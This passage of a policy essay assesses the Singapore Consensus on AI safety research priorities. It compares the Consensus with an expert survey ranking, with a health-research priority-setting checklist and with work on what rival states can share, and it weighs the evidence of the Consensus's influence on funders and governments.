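| 74 | Double descent and overparameterisation | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
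| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The bottom three are all mathematical theory about how neural networks learn. In the Consensus, four of the top five would fall under risk assessment, and the fifth, the monitoring of agents, would fall under control. None would fall under development, the longest chapter in the 2025 edition.

That doesn't mean the chapter is too long, because two years and $10 million may be enough for a good new test but probably not for a new way of building AI systems. Respondents rated access control, which limits who can reach a model and how, as important as tests for deception, but it came 44th because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A government with fifty times as much to spend would want a different list. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes, lasting two to five years, for security work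 of this kind.

The ranking is also based on very few responses. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part. Only three of them rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all three strongly agreed that it was important. If one of them had chosen "neutral", the area's score would have fallen to about 18.4 and the area would have dropped to sixth place. O'Brien and colleagues sensibly describe the results as directional.

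Respondents may also have favoured their own subjects. The invitation list started with people who had written well-known papers in each area, and the instructions encouraged respondents to rate the areas they knew. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong signal for funders, but one would also expect this result from specialists rating their own fields.

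Twenty-nine areas are unranked because too few people rated them, not because they scored low. They include everything under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues were treating automated AI research as a serious concern, so a funder who read its missing score as a low one would have made a big mistake.

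Despite its weaknesses, the survey shows disagreement that the Consensus omits. Respondents were most divided over verifiable and robust architectures, the subject closest to the 2025 Consensus's section on what it calls guaranteed safety by design. The 12 people who rated the subject gave it an average importance of 3.92, but their ratings varied so widely that some must have thought it vital and others nearly worthless.

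O'Brien and colleagues criticise the Consensus and several other overviews of the field for not explicitly ranking research directions. They argue that without a ranking, funders may follow the most visible laboratories and the prevailing approaches, and overlook less publicised work. The criticism is fair, but a ranking based on three answers can also mislead. Each Singapore meeting drew about twice as many people as answered the survey. If the organisers asked all attendees to score the topics, and published the spread as well as the averages, they would have a better ranking than either document offers now.

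### The Consensus against a checklist

Medical researchers have more practice at setting priorities. *Reporting guideline for priority setting of health research (REPRISE)* summarises the James Lind Alliance process, in which patients, caregivers and clinicians suggest questions in a survey. The organisers check the questions, run a second survey to narrow them down, and hold workshops that produce a top ten for funders. The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative's method instead pools individual experts' scores on five weighted criteria.

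Viergever, Olifson and colleagues say in *A checklist for health research priority setting* (2010) that no single method of setting priorities suits every case. They reviewed published advice and exercises at the World Health Organization (WHO), interviewed people with experience of them, and drew up nine themes that any priority-setting exercise should consider. They meant the checklist mainly for planning, but it also works for reviewing past exercises. In *Using the Nine Common Themes of Good Practice checklist* (2016), Mador, Kornas and colleagues applied it to a public health programme in Ontario. The table applies it to the Consensus.

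| Theme | What the organisers should do | What the Singapore organisers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | State the resources, focus, audience and values | Defined the scope and audience, but set no budget or overall time frame |
| Comprehensive approach | Consider using an established step-by-step method | Used their own method without explaining the choice |
| Inclusiveness | Decide who should take part, and why | Invited companies, governments, academics and civil society, but didn't explain how they chose them |
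| Information gathering | Collect evidence on needs, gaps and current efforts | Drew on many earlier agendas, but gave little information on current spending by topic |
| Planning for implementation | Establish early who will carry out the research, and how | Invited some funders and developers, but assigned no tasks |
| Criteria | Choose criteria for comparing topics | Stated none in 2025; stressed recent developments in 2026 |
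| Method of deciding | Choose consensus, pooled rankings or both | Sought consensus through comments |
| Evaluation | Decide when and how to review the priorities and the process | Published a second edition, but no review of what the first achieved |
| Transparency | Report who set the priorities and exactly how | Named the participants and outlined the steps, but didn't record disagreements |

The Consensus does best on information gathering and fairly well on inclusiveness. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the writers came from only some parts of the world, that they drafted the text in English, and that the discussion leaves out most of the estimated 6.8 billion people who don't use generative AI.

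Conflicts of interest deserve more attention than either edition gives them. Viergever and colleagues recommend agreeing on an open procedure for handling them. Company staff helped to write an agenda that includes how outsiders should audit their employers. They may know better than anyone what an auditor would need to see, but they may also want to withhold it. A statement that everyone spoke in a personal capacity doesn't remove that conflict.

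The missing criteria also mean that two participants can support the same topic for incompatible reasons. Viergever and colleagues note that criteria usually include benefit ("should we do it?") and feasibility ("can we do it?"), which are close to importance and tractability in the expert survey. One participant may want research on machine unlearning because she thinks it could stop a biological attack, while another expects little from it but considers it cheap. Both approve the paragraph, and a funder can't tell whether to spend a lot or a little on the topic.

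An organisation can act on its priorities more easily if it has its own money. *A clinical research priority setting study* describes an Australian centre for clinical research on new drugs of concern that already had funds for two clinical trials, seed grants and fellowships when it set its priorities, so its staff knew what the list was for. The Singapore organisers had no such research budget, but their 2025 participants included people with access to one, from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Viergever and colleagues expect that priorities are more likely to turn into research if funders are involved from the start.

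The Singapore organisers did roughly what the WHO usually does. Robert Terry, who co-wrote the checklist, and his colleagues later examined 116 documents from the WHO's headquarters. They found 2,145 research priorities, few of which came from a published priority-setting method, according to *Ethics and health research priority setting*. Expert consultation was the most common approach. *What do we know about evidence-informed priority setting processes* reports that almost 70% of the priorities involved no further criteria for ranking them by health impact, feasibility or cost.

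### What rivals can agree to share

Both editions highlight "areas of mutual interest", the research that rivals can share without losing much competitive advantage. Song and colleagues compare such sharing to that of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information.

The idea comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. Bengio and Mindermann, who helped to produce the Consensus, are among the paper's authors. It judges research by what could go wrong if rival states worked on it together:

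- The research could make AI more capable everywhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models safer but also more useful.
- It could help the weaker side catch up.
- It could reveal secrets. People who test whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon need to know something about building one.
- It could give one side an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

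Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of research by these standards and found two that may be particularly suitable: verification mechanisms, which let each side check what the other is doing with AI, and shared protocols. Verification does well because a method of checking compliance is of little use in a treaty if it's secret, since the other side has no reason to trust it. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on verifying nuclear tests while they were still enemies.

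One side may also gain by sharing a safety technology with the other. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries were safer if neither set off a bomb by accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Few AI safety methods are as easy to separate from the technology they protect.

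Bucknall and colleagues looked at the risks of cooperating in each area, and they state that they did not investigate the specific benefits. Their findings therefore indicate where rivals can work together fairly safely, which may not be where research is most needed. The expert survey suggests that the two can differ a good deal. Tests for weapons-related abilities came second in the survey, but Bucknall and colleagues use them as an example of work that could leak secrets. Monitoring and verification built into hardware came 49th. (The survey didn't ask how useful each area would be for a treaty, and hardware is only one way to verify an agreement.)

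Song and colleagues cite the same paper when they include "certain" risk evaluations among the areas of mutual interest. The qualification matters because rivals could share a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm without much worry, but would be foolish to share one that listed the hardest steps in making a pathogen.

A text that needs approval from people in competing companies and countries will favour topics of mutual interest. Nobody loses by agreeing that serious accidents need investigation, for example. Participants are likely to object to a proposal that would expose a company's training methods or help one country more than another, and the easiest way to deal with an objection is to make the wording vaguer or drop the topic. Participants may also keep their best ideas to themselves. A scientist whose employer has found a cheaper way to train a safe model has little reason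 to propose it to competitors.

The effect has limits, because Song and colleagues also cover research on which the parties compete. But a single foundation or ministry doesn't need a rival's consent, and it can give less weight to whether a topic is easy to share. The Consensus is more directly useful to researchers who want to work across borders, and they don't have to wait for a treaty. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook the UK in 2017 as the most frequent source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers.

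### The same research, sorted by harm

The 2026 edition's note for policymakers is the part most likely to help funders. It lists about 35 research directions under seven headings, and each section opens with what is at stake.

Suppose a foundation exists to prevent pandemics. In the main text, it would have to search every chapter. In the note, it finds four entries together: studies of how much AI helps an attacker, paired with thresholds for unacceptable risk; filters for training data; methods that durably remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models; and screening of DNA orders. These come from three of the four areas. (The entries don't include watching for users who seek help with a biological attack, which seems an oversight.)

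The note also distinguishes problems that need more research from those that mainly need something else. On child safety, Bengio and colleagues consider the science comparatively mature and say that a lack of standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can't easily remove is holding back progress. A charity might therefore spend less on inventing detection tools and more on getting companies to use existing ones. The four areas don't capture this difference, since mature and speculative methods both count as development if developers use them before release.

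Most funders and officials are responsible for a problem, such as terrorism or consumer protection, rather than a stage in the life of an AI system. Bengio and colleagues seem to have added the note because they found that the main structure didn't serve these readers well enough. They still don't compare the seven problems, estimate what any of the research would cost, or say who already funds it. O'Brien and colleagues also asked their respondents which indicators would best measure progress in each area, which a funder would want to know before committing money.

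The note comes closest to a ranking in its final list of five directions that recur across the headings: risk thresholds, secure access for outside testers, safety within organisations, incident reporting, and hardware that lets companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments. Funding these should help with several harms at once. Narrower topics can still be vital, though. For example, DNA screening appears under only one heading, but it may do more than any of the five to stop an engineered pandemic.

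### Mention and influence

In *Strengthening global AI safety*, Singapore's officials describe their aims for the first edition of the Singapore Consensus, which were to give governments and developers a research roadmap, provide a common language for cooperation, and encourage universities to take up advanced safety research. They also mention a regional challenge in which experts from several Asian countries tested AI models in local languages, but they present it as another Singaporean initiative and not as a result of the Consensus.

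The most prominent mention came on 28 October 2026, at an online meeting on frontier AI safety with 22 countries and the European Commission. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, proposed a small, voluntary pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. Countries would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. Wong wanted to include near misses. He said that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but that governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures.

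He named the Consensus in the same speech. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* describes it as a useful foundation for countries to build on, and both outlets report that he also cited the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Neither reports that he took the idea for the pilot from the Consensus.

Wong might have taken the idea from the Consensus. Both editions recommend sharing records of serious incidents and, like Wong, compare this to aviation. But aviation is the obvious example for anyone who proposes incident reporting, and a series of break-ins by AI agents that summer had given governments a more pressing reason to want it. Wong also leads the government that organised the Consensus, so his praise is weak evidence of its reputation elsewhere. A mention by a government with no stake in the text would be better evidence.

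Influence is hard to establish even when research closely matches the agenda. Song and colleagues built their draft of the Consensus partly from documents by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. If one of these organisations now funds work on monitoring AI agents, for example, the project will fit the Consensus whether or not anyone there has read it. The organisation may be following its own earlier plans, which the Consensus drew on. Citations can also be weak evidence of influence. O'Brien and colleagues recommend the Consensus as further reading for people who set funding priorities, but they had finished collecting their data before it existed.

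A funder that changed its plans after reading the Consensus, or a call for proposals that took its topics from a particular section, would be much better evidence. The closest so far are the offers of funding that Josephine Teo mentioned in May 2026, which are not yet grants. If the money arrives, the donors will have to choose which projects to fund first, which the contributors did not do.
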